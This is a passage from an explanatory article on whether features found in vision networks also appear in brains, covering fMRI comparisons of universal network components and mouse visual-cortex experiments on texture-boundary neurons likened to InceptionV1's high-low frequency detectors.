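Comparing networks with brains can help rule out several of the rival explanations at once. Brains are not trained on ImageNet, and Bosch and colleagues note that a brain cannot copy the same filter weights to every position the way a convolutional network does. If a brain and a network still develop the same feature, a shared dataset or convolution is an unlikely cause.

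Chen and Bonner compared their networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity. They tested how well a weighted sum of activity in a person's visual cortex could predict each component of a network.

Components that were universal among networks also tended to be predictable from brains. The correlation between the two was 0.61 for networks with different seeds, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different tasks. The correlation arises partly because components that capture more variation are easier to predict from anything. After Chen and Bonner adjusted for the components' rank, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. Very few components were predictable from brains but specific to a few networks. In untrained networks, even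 the universal components resembled brain activity much less, so passing the same photographs through layers of filters doesn't fully explain the similarity.

They then reduced each network to its ten, or even five, most universal components. Its overall similarity to the brain hardly fell, and for the trained networks it rose slightly. This could mean that a few universal components account for nearly everything networks and brains have in common, or that the measure barely detects anything else. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, point out that such measures give most weight to the few components with the largest variance. With a more sensitive method, they found that different people's brains share many more dimensions than those few. A network might match some or none of these additional dimensions without much effect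 on its score.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* cites earlier findings that training data and objective often affect how closely a network resembles brains more than architecture does. Chen and Bonner accept that such differences exist and claim only that a core of representations recurs despite them. They also warn that universality is relative to the networks compared. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, a red-pixel count would be a universal feature of those networks, but it wouldn't help anyone understand vision.

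The main limitation for a catalogue of features is the low resolution of the scans. Each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the results provide even less information about single neurons than the monkey recordings do.

### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Recordings from single neurons come closer to the test that Olah and colleagues proposed, which was to find in an animal a feature first noticed in artificial networks. Ding and colleagues found their candidates for high-low frequency detectors in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Their experiment took two days:

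1. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. They used this model to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, and then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still reaching at least 85 percent of the maximum predicted response.
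4. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction. For many neurons, the varied images had the same pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view and different pieces of one texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*. To test it, they built images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of the texture in the other. In recordings from living mice, these images produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, while images with texture throughout produced 31 percent.

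The evidence about frequency comes mostly from the model, in which 76.5 percent of neurons prefer finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part. The researchers also took outlines from photographs of birds and filled the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and orientations. The model predicted that 99.1 percent of 1,200 neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent. The effect of frequency was weak with natural images, where the median correlation between fineness of detail and predicted response was 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

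Like high-low frequency detectors, most of these mouse neurons prefer fine detail on one side and coarser patterns on the other, and they seem to help find the boundaries of objects. But the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine or coarse detail of almost any kind, while the mouse neurons are more selective. When the researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with textures preferred by other neurons, its response fell to 74 percent. When they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs, it fell to 55 percent. A neuron that mainly compared frequencies should have kept responding strongly to many of these replacements. A large share of the neurons prefer a difference in orientation, which also suggests that high-low frequency detectors belong to a broader family of texture-boundary detectors.

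Ding and colleagues let the neurons' responses determine the images and drew the comparison with high-low frequency detectors in their discussion. They had not set out to look for these detectors, so they are less likely to have found the two-part structure because they expected it. But this also means that nobody had specified beforehand how similar a mouse neuron would have to be to count as a match. The two lines of research were also not entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's authors, is among the neuroscientists whom *Zoom In* thanks for discussing links between the fields.

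The model that predicted the neurons' preferences was a convolutional network, so its architecture might explain some of the similarity. The researchers obtained similar images with a different model architecture, and recordings on the second day confirmed that the images excited the neurons. These checks give less support to the finding that the neurons prefer frequency boundaries. The natural images in these tests were also photographs. The camera blur that makes high-low frequency detectors useful to InceptionV1 may matter less to a mouse, which could have developed similar neurons to separate objects from backgrounds with a different texture.

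The prediction has therefore come partly true. These neurons arose in mice without ImageNet labels or gradient descent on photographs, but it is still uncertain whether they detect the same feature as those in InceptionV1. Researchers could test this by showing mice drawn patterns with fine detail on one side and a smooth surface on the other, changing the texture while keeping its frequency the same, and rotating the boundary through all orientations. If the neurons kept responding when only the texture changed, and different neurons responded as the boundary turned, the case for a shared feature would be much stronger.
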